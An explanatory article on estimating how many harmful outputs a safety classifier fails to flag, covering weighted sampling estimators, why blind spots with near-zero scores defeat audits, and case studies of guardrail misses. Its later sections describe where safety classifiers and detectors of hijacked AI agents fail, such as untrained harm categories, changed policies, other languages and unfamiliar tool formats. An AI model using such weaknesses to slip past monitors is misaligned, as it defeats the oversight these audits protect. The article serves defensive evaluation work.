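# Auditing outputs a safety classifier did not flag: failures hidden by near-zero sampling probabilities

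## How a weighted audit of unflagged outputs works

A safety classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model, that scores each output of another model by how likely it is to be harmful. Outputs that score at or above a threshold set by the developer are blocked or sent to a reviewer. The rest are unflagged and reach the user, though some of them are harmful. Here, a failure is any output that is harmful under the developer's written policy, whatever its score.

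A weighted audit estimates how many unflagged outputs are failures without labelling them all. The auditor draws a sample that favours high-scoring outputs and has people or models label it. To correct for the uneven chances of selection, the auditor then gives more weight to sampled outputs that were less likely to be chosen. Survey statisticians developed the method in the 1940s and 1950s for populations of very unequal units. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a course text, gives the example of estimating how many jobs are open in a city. Most firms are small but most openings are in large firms, so a sample that favours large firms should give a better estimate of the total.

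### Why flags and plain random samples fall short

The easiest way to estimate the number of failures is to count the confirmed ones among the flagged outputs. This count is too low whenever the classifier misses a failure. An operator who investigates only items above the threshold is, in the words of *Classifier Performance Estimation with Unbalanced, Partially Labeled Data* (2018), "blind to the number of missed detections".

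Estimating the number of failures from the classifier's scores does not fix this. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a study of how to estimate the share of toxic comments on social media, Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against both counting the items above a threshold and adding up the scores as if they were probabilities. One reason is that the scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. If they were, a fifth of all outputs that score 0.2 would be failures, for example. The other reason is that the data may differ from the classifier's training data. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was trained on comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and researchers then ran it on Reddit and YouTube.

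So someone has to label unflagged outputs. A plain random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but because failures are rare, most of the labels go to harmless text. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, a 2019 account of how Google measures policy violations on YouTube, Liu says that an estimate needs roughly 100 positive labels to keep its relative error within 20%. This is because the number of failures in a sample expected to contain $k$ of them has a standard error of about $\sqrt{k}$. With 100 failures, the relative standard error is 10%, and two standard errors make 20%. If one unflagged output in a thousand is a failure, finding 100 failures takes about 100,000 labels. With only 2,000 labels, the auditor can expect to find two failures, and about one such sample in seven contains none.

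### The two estimators

Let $N$ be the number of unflagged outputs, and let $y_i = 1$ if output $i$ is a failure and $0$ otherwise. The auditor wants to know the total number of failures, $\tau = \sum_i y_i$. Like Liu, we assume that the labels are correct.

The auditor makes $n$ draws with replacement, and each draw picks output $i$ with draw probability $p_i$. Sampling in proportion to the score $s_i$ means

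$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{S}, \qquad S = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N,$$

so that an output with a score of 0.2 is twenty times as likely to come up as one with a score of 0.01. This requires a stored score for every unflagged output, since $S$ runs over all of them.

The inclusion probability $\pi_i$ is the chance that output $i$ enters the sample at all, which is one minus the chance that every draw misses it:

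$$\pi_i = 1 - (1 - p_i)^n \approx n p_i \quad \text{when } np_i \text{ is small.}$$

The weight of a sampled output is $1/\pi_i$. Strief and Meeden write in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that this weight is usually interpreted as the number of population units the sampled unit represents.

Two estimators of $\tau$ use these quantities. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator averages over draws and counts an output again each time it comes up. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator adds up the weights of the failures in the sample and counts each distinct output once:

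$$\hat\tau_{HH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{draws}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}, \qquad \hat\tau_{HT} = \sum_{\text{distinct outputs}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Both are unbiased if every failure has a positive probability of selection, and the proofs are short. For Hansen-Hurwitz, one draw yields $y_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$, so its expected value is $\sum_i p_i \cdot y_i/p_i = \sum_i y_i = \tau$, and the average of $n$ such draws has the same expected value. For Horvitz-Thompson, Aronow and Samii, in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, write the sum over the whole population with an indicator $I_i$ that equals 1 if output $i$ is in the sample. Only $I_i$ is random and its expected value is $\pi_i$, so

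$$E[\hat\tau_{HT}] = \sum_i E[I_i]\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \tau.$$

Harmless outputs add zero to the estimate whether or not the audit samples them, so strictly only failures need a positive sampling probability. But nobody knows in advance which outputs are failures, so in practice every output needs one.

Take six unflagged outputs, A to F, with scores 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The scores add up to 1, so they are also the draw probabilities. A and D are failures, and $\tau = 2$. The auditor makes two draws. A then has inclusion probability $1 - 0.70^2 = 0.51$ and a weight of 1.96, while D has inclusion probability $1 - 0.85^2 = 0.2775$ and a weight of 3.60. These are all the results the audit can have:

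| Outputs drawn | Probability | Hansen-Hurwitz | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.3025 | 0 | 0 |
| A and a harmless output | 0.3300 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| D and a harmless output | 0.1650 | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| A twice | 0.0900 | 3.33 | 1.96 |
| D twice | 0.0225 | 6.67 | 3.60 |
| A and D | 0.0900 | 5.00 | 5.56 |

Multiply each estimate by its probability, add up either column, and the sum is exactly 2. No single row gives 2, though, and three audits in ten report no failures at all. This is what design-unbiased means: correct on average over all the samples the design could draw. (The two estimators differ visibly here because repeats are common. When every $np_i$ is small, hardly any output comes up twice and the two nearly coincide.)

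### Why auditors sample by score

Unbiasedness holds for any positive draw probabilities, so the choice among them turns on variance. For a count of failures, the variance of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau_{HH}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i:\,y_i=1} \frac{1}{p_i} - \tau^2\right).$$

If the auditor could make $p_i$ proportional to $y_i$, every draw would land on a failure, each would give $1/p_i = \tau$, and the variance would be zero. But the auditor would need to know in advance which outputs are failures. In practice, the auditor can only guess each output's chance of being a failure. The classifier's score is the obvious guess, and it is already computed for every output, so the usual design makes $p_i$ proportional to the score instead.

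Even when the scores are perfectly calibrated and all positive, sampling in strict proportion to them is on average no more precise than uniform random sampling. Let $g_i$ be the true chance that an output with the score of output $i$ is a failure, and let $p_i$ be the sampling probability of output $i$. The part of the expected variance that the auditor controls is $\sum_i g_i/p_i$, and Liu shows that this is smallest when $p_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{g_i}$. Sampling in proportion to $g_i$ itself draws outputs with high $g_i$ too often. It makes every term of the sum equal to $\sum_j g_j$, so the total is $N\sum_j g_j$, the same as under uniform sampling.

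Suppose the classifier gives 10,000 unflagged outputs a score of 0.05 and another 990,000 a score of about 0.0005. Each group contains 500 failures, and the auditor can label 2,000 outputs.

| Draw probability | Failures expected in the sample | Standard error of the estimate (true total 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 2 | about 710 |
| Proportional to the square root of the score | 10 | about 550 |
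| Proportional to the score | 50 | about 710 |

Sampling by score finds 25 times as many failures as the uniform sample. But nearly all of them come from the small group, where each adds 10 to the estimate. A failure from the large group adds about 990, and only about 40% of samples drawn this way contain one.

Sampling by score beats uniform sampling, often by a lot, when the low-scoring outputs hold fewer failures than their scores imply, but it does worse when they hold more. The case for sampling by score therefore depends on an assumption about how many failures there are among the many outputs with scores near zero, where it collects the fewest labels per output.

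### Google's use of the method on YouTube

Liu describes how Google used this method at scale. Google wanted regular estimates of how common violations were under each policy, such as those on spam, nudity and harassment. For the rarer policies, a uniform sample more often than not contained no violating videos. The team therefore sampled videos by classifier score and reweighted them. It also used post-stratification, estimating the violation rate within each band of scores and then averaging those rates, weighted by the bands' known sizes. Together, these methods more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30%.

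The team could seldom use raw scores as probabilities, because developers often train a classifier on data with extra positive examples, which distorts its scores. Instead, the team estimated the violation rate at each score from past labels. Liu describes two ways to do this. Regression fits a smooth curve and extends it from the high scores, where positives are plentiful, to the low ones. Bucketing groups the scores into bands and uses the observed rate in each. If a band has no past positives, its estimated rate is zero, and a sampling design based on that estimate draws nothing new from it. One unlucky sample, or one kind of violation that had not yet appeared, can therefore exclude part of the population from every later audit until somebody changes the band's boundaries.

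Liu also points out that low scores can become less trustworthy over time, because uploaders who want to evade enforcement may shift towards videos that the classifier handles badly. And if reviewers review the highest-scoring videos first, the labels still missing when the team computes the estimate belong mostly to low-scoring videos, which already had small chances of selection.

### Blind spots, and the difference between zero and nearly zero

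A blind spot is a group of real failures to which the classifier gives confidently low scores. Every classifier also makes scattered errors near its threshold, but a weighted audit is good at finding those because outputs that score just under the threshold are among the most likely to be selected. Failures in a blind spot go unflagged because their scores are low, and the same low scores give them almost no chance of being selected for the audit meant to find unflagged failures.

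The audit fails in different ways depending on whether the probability of selection is exactly zero or merely tiny. If it is zero for some failures, the proofs above do not hold. The terms for those failures drop out of the sum, and the expected value of the estimate is $\tau$ minus their number. More labels do not correct this, and neither does reweighting, because the required weight, $1/0$, is undefined. Aronow and Samii state the general result that unbiased estimation of totals is impossible without a known, positive inclusion probability for every unit.

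An output's sampling probability can be zero because its score band contained no past positives, as on YouTube, because the logging software rounded its score to 0.00, or because the designers set a cut-off. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) chose a cut-off in *Low-Shot Validation*. They wanted to measure a classifier's F-score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many true cases it finds, from fewer than 300 labels, for image categories that make up at most 0.1% of the data. Their method rescales the calibrated scores so that none is exactly zero, but for rare categories they sample only from the highest-scoring images. This pool is a few times the size of the set that the classifier labelled positive, and they widen it each round. They acknowledge that this can undersample the missed positives, but report that the reduction in variance far outweighs the slight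 bias. That trade is reasonable when the vast majority of true positives rank high in the score order, as they observe in their own setting. The positives in a blind spot rank low, so the bias can be as large as the blind spot itself.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is still unbiased when an inclusion probability is tiny but positive, and the problem is its variance. A failure with inclusion probability $\pi$ adds $1/\pi$ to the estimate if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has variance $(1-\pi)/\pi$. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* notes that the variance of the whole estimate may be very large when some inclusion probabilities are very small. If $\pi$ is 1 in 5,000, an auditor who repeats the audit every week will sample that failure about once in 96 years on average, and the estimate for that week will jump by 5,000.

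Basu (1971) made the same point in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner plans to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, an average one, and multiplying by 50. His statistician objects that this is biased, so they agree to pick one elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49. The draw picks Sambo, who weighs $y$, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the entire herd is $100y/99$, barely more than Sambo's own weight. Had the draw picked the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average to the true total over all possible draws, but every one of them is absurd.

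The elephants weigh roughly the same, but their chances of selection differ by a factor of several thousand. Failures in a blind spot are similar, since each adds one to the total, just as a high-scoring failure does, but is far less likely to be selected. In principle, more labels would fix this, because $\pi$ grows with $n$. But a 63% chance of sampling a particular output with draw probability $p$ requires about $1/p$ draws, and the same chance of sampling at least one of $m$ such outputs requires about $1/(mp)$. For a blind spot of 100 failures, each with a draw probability of one in a billion, that is about ten million labels.

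## How an unbiased audit can still give the wrong answer

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 unflagged outputs are failures. The classifier gives 10,000 outputs a score of 0.08, and 800 of these are failures, as the score implies. It gives the other 990,000 outputs a score of 0.000001. These outputs, with scores near zero, form the low-score region. Their scores imply about one failure, but the region contains 200, which are the blind spot. The auditor knows the scores but not the number of failures, and samples 2,000 times with replacement, selecting each output with probability proportional to its score.

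The scores add up to

$$S = 10{,}000 \times 0.08 + 990{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 800.99,$$

and everything else follows from dividing each score by $S$. With the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, each draw that lands on a failure adds $1/(np_i)$ to the estimate.

| | Outputs scoring 0.08 | Low-score region |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Failures | 800 | 200 |
| Chance that one draw picks a given output | 1 in 10,012 | 1 in 801 million |
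| Draws expected to land in the group | 1,997.5 | 2.5 |
| Failures expected among those draws | 159.8 | 0.0005 |
| Amount each drawn failure adds to the estimate | 5.006 | 400,495 |

Only two or three of the 2,000 labels go to the low-score region, which holds 99% of the outputs. One in 4,950 outputs in that region is a failure, so with an average of 2.5 draws, only about one audit in 2,000 finds a failure there.

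In all the other audits, the estimate depends only on how many draws land on the 800 higher-scoring failures. That number has a mean of 159.8 and a standard deviation of 12.1. Multiplying both by 5.006 gives an estimate near 800 with a standard error near 61. The usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) then runs from about 680 to 920. In the one audit in 2,000 that draws a blind-spot failure, the estimate is about 401,000.

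The average over all possible audits is still exactly right:

$$159.8 \times 5.006 + 0.0005 \times 400{,}495 \approx 800 + 200 = 1{,}000.$$

But about 99.9% of audits give an estimate below the true value of 1,000. The 95% interval reaches 1,000 only if at least 175 draws land on failures, instead of the expected 160, which happens in about 11% of audits. The interval therefore contains the true value only about one time in ten, mostly because the audit happened to draw too many failures of the kind the classifier already recognises.

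The rare high estimate is not much use to the auditor either. It implies that 40% of all unflagged outputs are harmful, and its 95% interval runs from about −384,000 to 1,186,000, with an upper limit above the total number of outputs. Anyone who got this result would suspect a bug and might well drop the output that caused it or cap its weight. If auditors always do that, the average estimate falls back to 800, so the estimator is unbiased only if they accept these implausible results unchanged.

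### Why the standard error gives no warning

The auditor cannot observe how estimates vary across audits, so the standard error has to come from the spread among the draws in a single audit:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{\text{draws}} \left(\frac{y_i}{p_i} - \hat\tau\right)^2.$$

In this formula, a sampled failure that scored 0.08 counts as 10,012, and any sampled harmless output counts as zero. The two or three low-score outputs in the sample each represent about 400,000 others, but because they are harmless, their weights are multiplied by zero and they count the same as harmless outputs that scored 0.08. In effect, the auditor computes the standard error from the failures found.

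The true standard error, from the variance formula in the previous section, is about 8,950, or nearly 150 times the reported 61. The 200 blind-spot failures account for more than 99.99% of the variance. The variance estimator $\hat V$ is also design-unbiased. It is about $61^2$ in almost every audit and about $400{,}000^2$ in one audit in 2,000, which averages out to $8{,}950^2$. The variance estimate therefore fails in the same audits as the estimate it is meant to check, because those audits sample no blind-spot failures.

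The audit provides little information about the low-score region. Even if half of the outputs there were failures, two draws would both be harmless a quarter of the time, and three draws would all be harmless an eighth of the time. About one audit in twelve includes no labels from this region, and its reported interval looks like the others.

Repeating the audit makes the reported interval worse. Suppose the auditor runs it every week for a year on a population with the same make-up and pools the results. There is about a 97% chance that none of the 52 samples contains a blind-spot failure. In that case the pooled estimate is still near 800, but the standard error shrinks to about 8 and the interval runs from about 783 to 817. The chance that the interval covers the true value falls from one in ten for a single audit to almost zero for the pooled audit.

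The bootstrap does not help. It is a common way to get an interval without assuming that the estimates follow a bell curve. The auditor draws 2,000 times with replacement from the 2,000 draws already made, recomputes the estimate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Every resample consists of outputs that are already in the original sample. If that sample has no blind-spot failure, neither does any resample, and the bootstrap gives about 680 to 920 again. It can correct for the shape of the distribution among the values in the sample, but it cannot supply a value that the sample lacks. (Some intervals do stay valid here, but they have to allow for failures that nobody drew.)

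Researchers who simulate rare accidents know the same problem from importance sampling, in which they run more simulations where they expect failures and reweight the results, as a score-weighted audit does. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on safety tests for self-driving cars, proves that if the sampling distribution misses one region of failures, the estimate can be far too low while its measured relative error looks reasonable. In the paper's example, a standard normal variable counts as a failure if it is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, and the tester samples only around $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 1/2$, the true failure probability is about 2.3%, nearly all of it in the lower tail, but the tester will almost always report about 0.003%.

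In that example the tester chose the wrong place to sample, but an automatic search can make the same mistake. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) runs a popular adaptive method that moves its sampling distribution towards the failures it has found so far. He uses it to estimate how often the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable can exceed 6, but the method concentrates on one of them, so its estimate is about half the true value.

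### The chance of finding nothing

Let the blind spot contain $k$ failures, each with draw probability $p$ and inclusion probability $\pi$. A single draw misses all of them with probability $1 - kp$, so the chance that the whole sample contains none is

$$(1 - kp)^n \approx e^{-nkp} \approx e^{-k\pi}$$

when $kp$ and $np$ are small. The exponent $k\pi$ is the number of blind-spot failures that the auditor can expect to draw. If their inclusion probabilities differ, the sum of those probabilities takes its place. In the running example $k\pi = 200 \times 0.0000025 = 0.0005$, and the chance of finding none is 99.95%.

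The formula also gives the chance of missing a much larger blind spot. Keep the scores and the 2,000 draws as they are and change only the number of failures in the low-score region:

| Failures in the low-score region | True total | Chance that the audit finds none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 99.95% |
| 2,000 | 2,800 | 99.5% |
| 20,000 | 20,800 | 95% |
| 200,000 | 200,800 | 61% |

In every row, an audit that finds none of the failures with near-zero sampling probabilities gives an estimate of about 800 failures, with an interval of about 680 to 920. An auditor who gets that result cannot tell which row describes the population.

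A failure's weight is $1/\pi$, so by the same rule the chance of finding none is $e^{-k/w}$, where $w$ is the weight each blind-spot failure would carry. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, $k\pi$ must be about 3, so $w$ can be at most a third of $k$. For a blind spot of 200 failures, the weights can be at most about 67, but those in the low-score region are about 400,000. The weights are a useful warning sign because an auditor can compute them from the scores before anyone labels anything.

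### What Basu's elephants show

In Basu's circus story, the same arithmetic applies to a sample of one elephant. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate of the herd's total weight is 4.04 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the other. These estimates average to the true total of 200 tonnes.

This is a fair complaint against anyone who defends a single estimate by saying that the method is unbiased. Basu's statistician loses his job after defending his estimate this way, citing a theorem that the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is the only one in its class with a certain optimality property.

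Much of the fault in the story lies in the sampling design, so it is less clear that the story counts against unbiased estimation itself. If each elephant had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would be 50 times the weight of the one selected, which is the kind of estimate the owner wanted. His own plan to weigh only Sambo works because he has good information about the other 49: a list of their weights from three years ago and the trainer's assurance that Sambo is still about average. But an auditor's information about unlabeled outputs is mainly the classifier's score, which is wrong in a blind spot.

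So a biased estimator that would have rescued the circus does not rescue the audit. The standard one is the Hájek estimator, which *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) credits to Basu's 1971 essay. It divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights and multiplies by the known population size:

$$\hat\tau_{H} = N \, \frac{\sum y_i/\pi_i}{\sum 1/\pi_i}.$$

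With one elephant in the sample, the sampling weights cancel and the estimate is 50 times that elephant's weight, whichever elephant is drawn. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, notes that this estimator is biased but often has a smaller mean squared error than Horvitz-Thompson, and that the bias disappears when all units have the same value. The elephants come close to meeting that condition, but the outputs don't, because 999 in 1,000 have the value zero and the rest have the value one.

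In the running example, the Hájek estimator is much worse. The sum of the weights depends almost entirely on how many draws land in the low-score region. If none do, the estimate is about 80,000 failures, because the auditor applies the higher-scoring group's 8% failure rate to all million outputs. With one such draw the estimate is about 1,950, with two about 990, and with three about 660. The 990 is close to the truth by accident, because two harmless low-score draws would give the same figure if the low-score region contained no failures.

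### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem and reported it in 2022. It had trained a classifier to filter a language model that continued short pieces of fan fiction, rejecting any continuation in which somebody is newly injured. The researchers set the threshold so low, at a score of about 0.002, that the filter also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. People then labelled 100,033 new snippets, each a prompt with one continuation. Of these, 2,447 were injurious, and the baseline classifier had let through 2 of them.

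From these labels, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, estimated how often the filtered system would produce an injury. In use, the system generates continuations for a prompt until the classifier accepts one, so even a prompt whose continuations are usually rejected ends up with an accepted one. The test set had only one continuation per prompt, so such prompts seldom appeared among the accepted snippets, and the raw share of injuries in those snippets would have given them too little weight. To correct for this, the researchers generated 100 more continuations for each prompt, measured the fraction the classifier accepted, and weighted the prompt by one divided by that fraction. The weights ranged from 1 to 100.

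The estimate for the baseline classifier was 3.0 failures per 100,000 outputs, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0 to 7.0. The interval is based on only two failures. About 13% of resamples include neither, so the lower end is zero. The upper end comes from resamples that include them several times. A resample can contain a failure from a heavily weighted prompt only if the test set already had one.

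Ziegler and colleagues themselves warn that the bootstrap probably understates the error. With so few misses in the data, they had likely failed to catch a small number of high-weight ones, which would make the true rate substantially higher. As a rough calculation, the weights of the accepted snippets should add up to about the number of prompts, or 100,000. One more miss with a weight of 100 would therefore have added about 100 failures per 100,000, more than thirty times the whole estimate.

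The Redwood test set was random, and its unequal weights came from repeated generation rather than sampling by score. Its largest weight was only 100 times the smallest, compared with 80,000 times in the running example, so the result is a mild case of the same problem. It also shows only that such failures may exist, since nobody later found any high-weight misses that the test set lacked and corrected the rate.

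### Understated accounts

Financial auditors faced a version of this problem decades earlier. To check a company's accounts, they often use monetary-unit sampling, which selects items with probability proportional to their recorded value. As the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes it, the auditor adds up the recorded amounts, picks dollars at fixed intervals along the running total, and examines the items those dollars fall in. Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented what was apparently the first such plan in 1963.

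One of his reasons was that the standard methods broke down when errors were rare. If a sample contains no errors, the estimated standard deviation of the total error is zero, so the estimate appears perfectly certain. Neter and Loebbecke later tested the usual intervals on populations built from real audit data. The National Academies report the results for an unbiased estimator with sampling by recorded value, the same combination as in a score-weighted audit. In one population where 0.5% of items were wrong, nominal 95.4% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 17.5% of the simulated samples of 100 items.

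Stringer's method replaced these intervals with an upper bound that works even when the sample contains no errors. But it assumes that every error is an overstatement, and that no item is overstated by more than its recorded value. The design suits overstated items because the error makes them more likely to be sampled, but it makes understated items less likely to be sampled. If a company owes a supplier $50,000 and has recorded $50, the debt is a thousand times less likely to be sampled than if the company had recorded it correctly. An item recorded at zero cannot be sampled at all, and the National Academies say that auditors should examine such items separately.

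The classifier's score corresponds to the recorded value. A failure with a score of 0.000001 is like a debt entered in the books at a millionth of its size. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* notes that the method will probably not select small recorded amounts, and describes it as less suitable for inventory counts, where some items may be understated and others overstated. Ciferi's *Side-by-side comparison* of sampling methods rates it weak for finding understatements, for the same reason.

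Accountants can often anticipate the direction of errors from the kind of account. In the studies the National Academies review, errors in receivables were mostly overstatements, errors in inventory went both ways about equally often, and errors in payables and purchases tended to be understatements. An auditor can therefore use monetary-unit sampling for receivables and choose another method for payables. Someone auditing a safety classifier similarly needs to know which kinds of output it tends to score too low.

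## Deciding where the classifier may be confidently wrong

Before drawing any sample, an auditor can list the kinds of output that a classifier probably scores too low. Published tests of safety classifiers help with this, but most report only a miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that score below the threshold. The auditor also needs to know how far below the threshold the missed items scored, because a score-weighted audit easily finds the ones just under it.

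### How low is too low

Sampling by score multiplies an output's chance of selection by about $s_i/\bar s$ compared with uniform sampling, where $\bar s = S/N$ is the average score of the unflagged outputs. It therefore makes failures that score above this average more likely to be sampled and those that score below it less likely.

In the running example, the average score is about 0.0008. If the 200 failures in the low-score region had scored 0.05, the audit would have drawn about 25 of them. At 0.006, it would have drawn about three, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. They actually scored 0.000001, about 1/800 of the average.

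A classifier can miss nearly every case of some types of abuse and still give an auditor useful scores. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) tests a model that sorts traffic to an AI service into benign use and several types of abuse, and picks the most probable class each time. Because 98% of the traffic is benign, the model picks "benign" in almost every close case. It almost never picks "jailbreak" (an attempt to get round a model's safety training) or "distillation" (copying a model by training another on its outputs), and its F-scores for them are 0.01 and 0.00. Yet the probabilities it gives these two classes rank the true cases well. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, is 0.88 for jailbreaks and 0.79 for distillation. An audit that sampled by these probabilities would soon find the missed cases.

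*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how low missed cases score. It tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful, on 1,609 responses from WildGuardTest, a human-labelled test set. Jev gave 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) a probability below 0.07. It was never equally confident that a harmless response was harmful. About 25 of the 30 scored between 0.01 and 0.07, and the other five (1.9% of the harmful responses) scored below about 0.01. In the running example, an output scoring between 0.01 and 0.07 has between a 1 in 40 and a 1 in 6 chance of being sampled, so an audit would probably find some of the 25. Whether it could find the other five depends on how far below 0.01 they scored.

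Two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 responses. If the errors of Jev and Llama-Guard-3 were independent, they would share only about three. Much of the blind spot therefore seems to come from something the classifiers have in common, and a newer version of Jev still had 29 confident misses. (LLM judges may not help much either: Rao (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found them mostly wrong in the same places as Jev on general grading tasks.)

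Some of these misses may be borderline cases. Lee and colleagues also had two annotators label 200 responses from a model in training. They agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance, and they never both labeled a response harmful when Jev had confidently passed it.

### Harm types absent from the training labels

A classifier learns from labelled examples which features separate harmful text from harmless text. It has no general concept of harm, and it will not necessarily give an unfamiliar kind of harm a middling score. If text that coaches someone to gamble resembles harmless text about card games and probability, the classifier will tend to give it a similar near-zero score.

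Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, documented a case of this in its own guardrail, a classifier that screens prompts and responses. The guardrail, deployed on 30 March 2026, was trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. These did not cover help with gambling, and no public benchmark measured it. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that such gaps surface mainly through customers, and give the example of a bank that reported gambling requests the guardrail had let through. On a test set the team built from live traffic, the guardrail caught only 42.58% of the harmful gambling cases. The company concluded that the guardrail missed these inputs because its training lacked the category, not because anyone had disguised them.

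Three updates aimed at other threats raised the guardrail's F-score on gambling only from 52 to 60 out of 100. After the company added 2,740 labelled examples about gambling, the guardrail caught 98.88% of the harmful cases. The model could therefore recognise the harm and had lacked only the labels.

The 42.58% detection rate does not show how low the missed cases scored. But since the guardrail caught some cases in the category, others may well have scored just under the threshold, where a weighted audit could have found them. Such an audit is less likely to find cases from a category that the classifier does not recognise at all.

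A harm category missing from the training data does not always create a blind spot. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data and tested the classifier on them. It did about as well on three of them as when trained on all topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. One plausible reason is that a request to reproduce a protected text looks much like an ordinary request for text and has little in common with requests for help with violence or fraud. So an auditor should check whether each new harm type resembles anything labeled harmful in the training data.

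It also helps to know how the developer made the training data. Many developers now have a language model write the examples from a list of harm types. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier trained this way, notes that the list's level of detail limits what the data can cover. Given a broad instruction such as "write examples of fraud", the generator produces only a few typical kinds. A category can therefore be on the developer's list while most of its variants are missing from the training data.

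A category can also be hard to learn because of how the policy defines it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares classifiers from four families, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest, and finds that they all fail on a category of harmful advice. The wording in this category overlaps with that of both good advice and other harm categories. When these classifiers err on harmful text, they overwhelmingly predict "safe" rather than the wrong kind of harm, so an auditor cannot expect text missed under one category to be flagged under a neighbouring one.

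### Policies that changed after training

A policy change is even more likely than a gap in the labels to cause near-zero scores. If the developer bans something the old policy allowed, the training data may well contain examples of it labelled harmless, in which case the classifier has learned to give these outputs low scores.

Some classifiers must be retrained to handle such a change. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, has a fixed set of 14 categories. Users can exempt a category, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that structural changes require retraining.

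The same problem arises when a company uses a classifier built for someone else's policy. Sangfor's policy, which follows Chinese content rules, bans false claims about which country a territory belongs to. On a test set of such claims, Ming and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3 and ShieldGemma-2B, Google's small safety classifier, caught almost none, with F-scores of 0.88 and 0.00 out of 100. The low scores are partly due to language, since both classifiers were designed mainly for English and the test set mixes English and Chinese.

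Newer classifiers read the policy as text each time they score something, so in principle the developer can change the policy without retraining, but the classifiers don't reliably follow the new text. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, finds that existing models often recognise risky content without reliably applying a changed policy to it.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) shows how this can produce confident errors. In the experiment, models chose between labels that each had a written definition. When the label names were changed to contradict their definitions, one model followed the names, and its accuracy fell to 13.57%. With ordinary labels, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 81% of comparisons. With contradictory labels this fell to 24%, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than correct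 ones. A developer who rewrites the definition of "harassment" but keeps the name could cause a milder version of this problem. However, the experiment used general decision tasks and deliberately misleading names, and a second model made identical decisions with ordinary and contradictory labels.

### Languages, formats and lengths unlike the training data

The evidence is mixed on whether safety measures work worst in languages with little training data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. They measured whether the models refused harmful requests, so their results don't directly show how a classifier would score the answers. A separate classifier has its own training data, and the auditor should check which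 languages that data covers. Gaps in coverage may also be hard to close. Sangfor tried to fix 15 new threats with automatically written training data and failed on only one, which was in a low-resource language that the models writing the data handled poorly.

An unfamiliar format can make the scores useless even for ranking. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied classifiers that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and score the likelihood that planted instructions have hijacked the agent. One of these classifiers counts how often each tool from the training data appears. If an agent uses only new tools, all those counts are zero, which never happened in the training data. Nearly 70% of the records in their second benchmark shared no tools with the first.

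Abbasi and colleagues measured ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless record. None of the detectors trained on the first benchmark did better than guessing on the second, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of these detectors reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second benchmark. The AUROC is more informative for an auditor than a miss rate because, if the ranking is no better than chance, failures score roughly like harmless outputs, most of which score near zero in ordinary traffic. An LLM-based monitor that had not been trained on either benchmark reached 0.930, so the attacks were recognisable.

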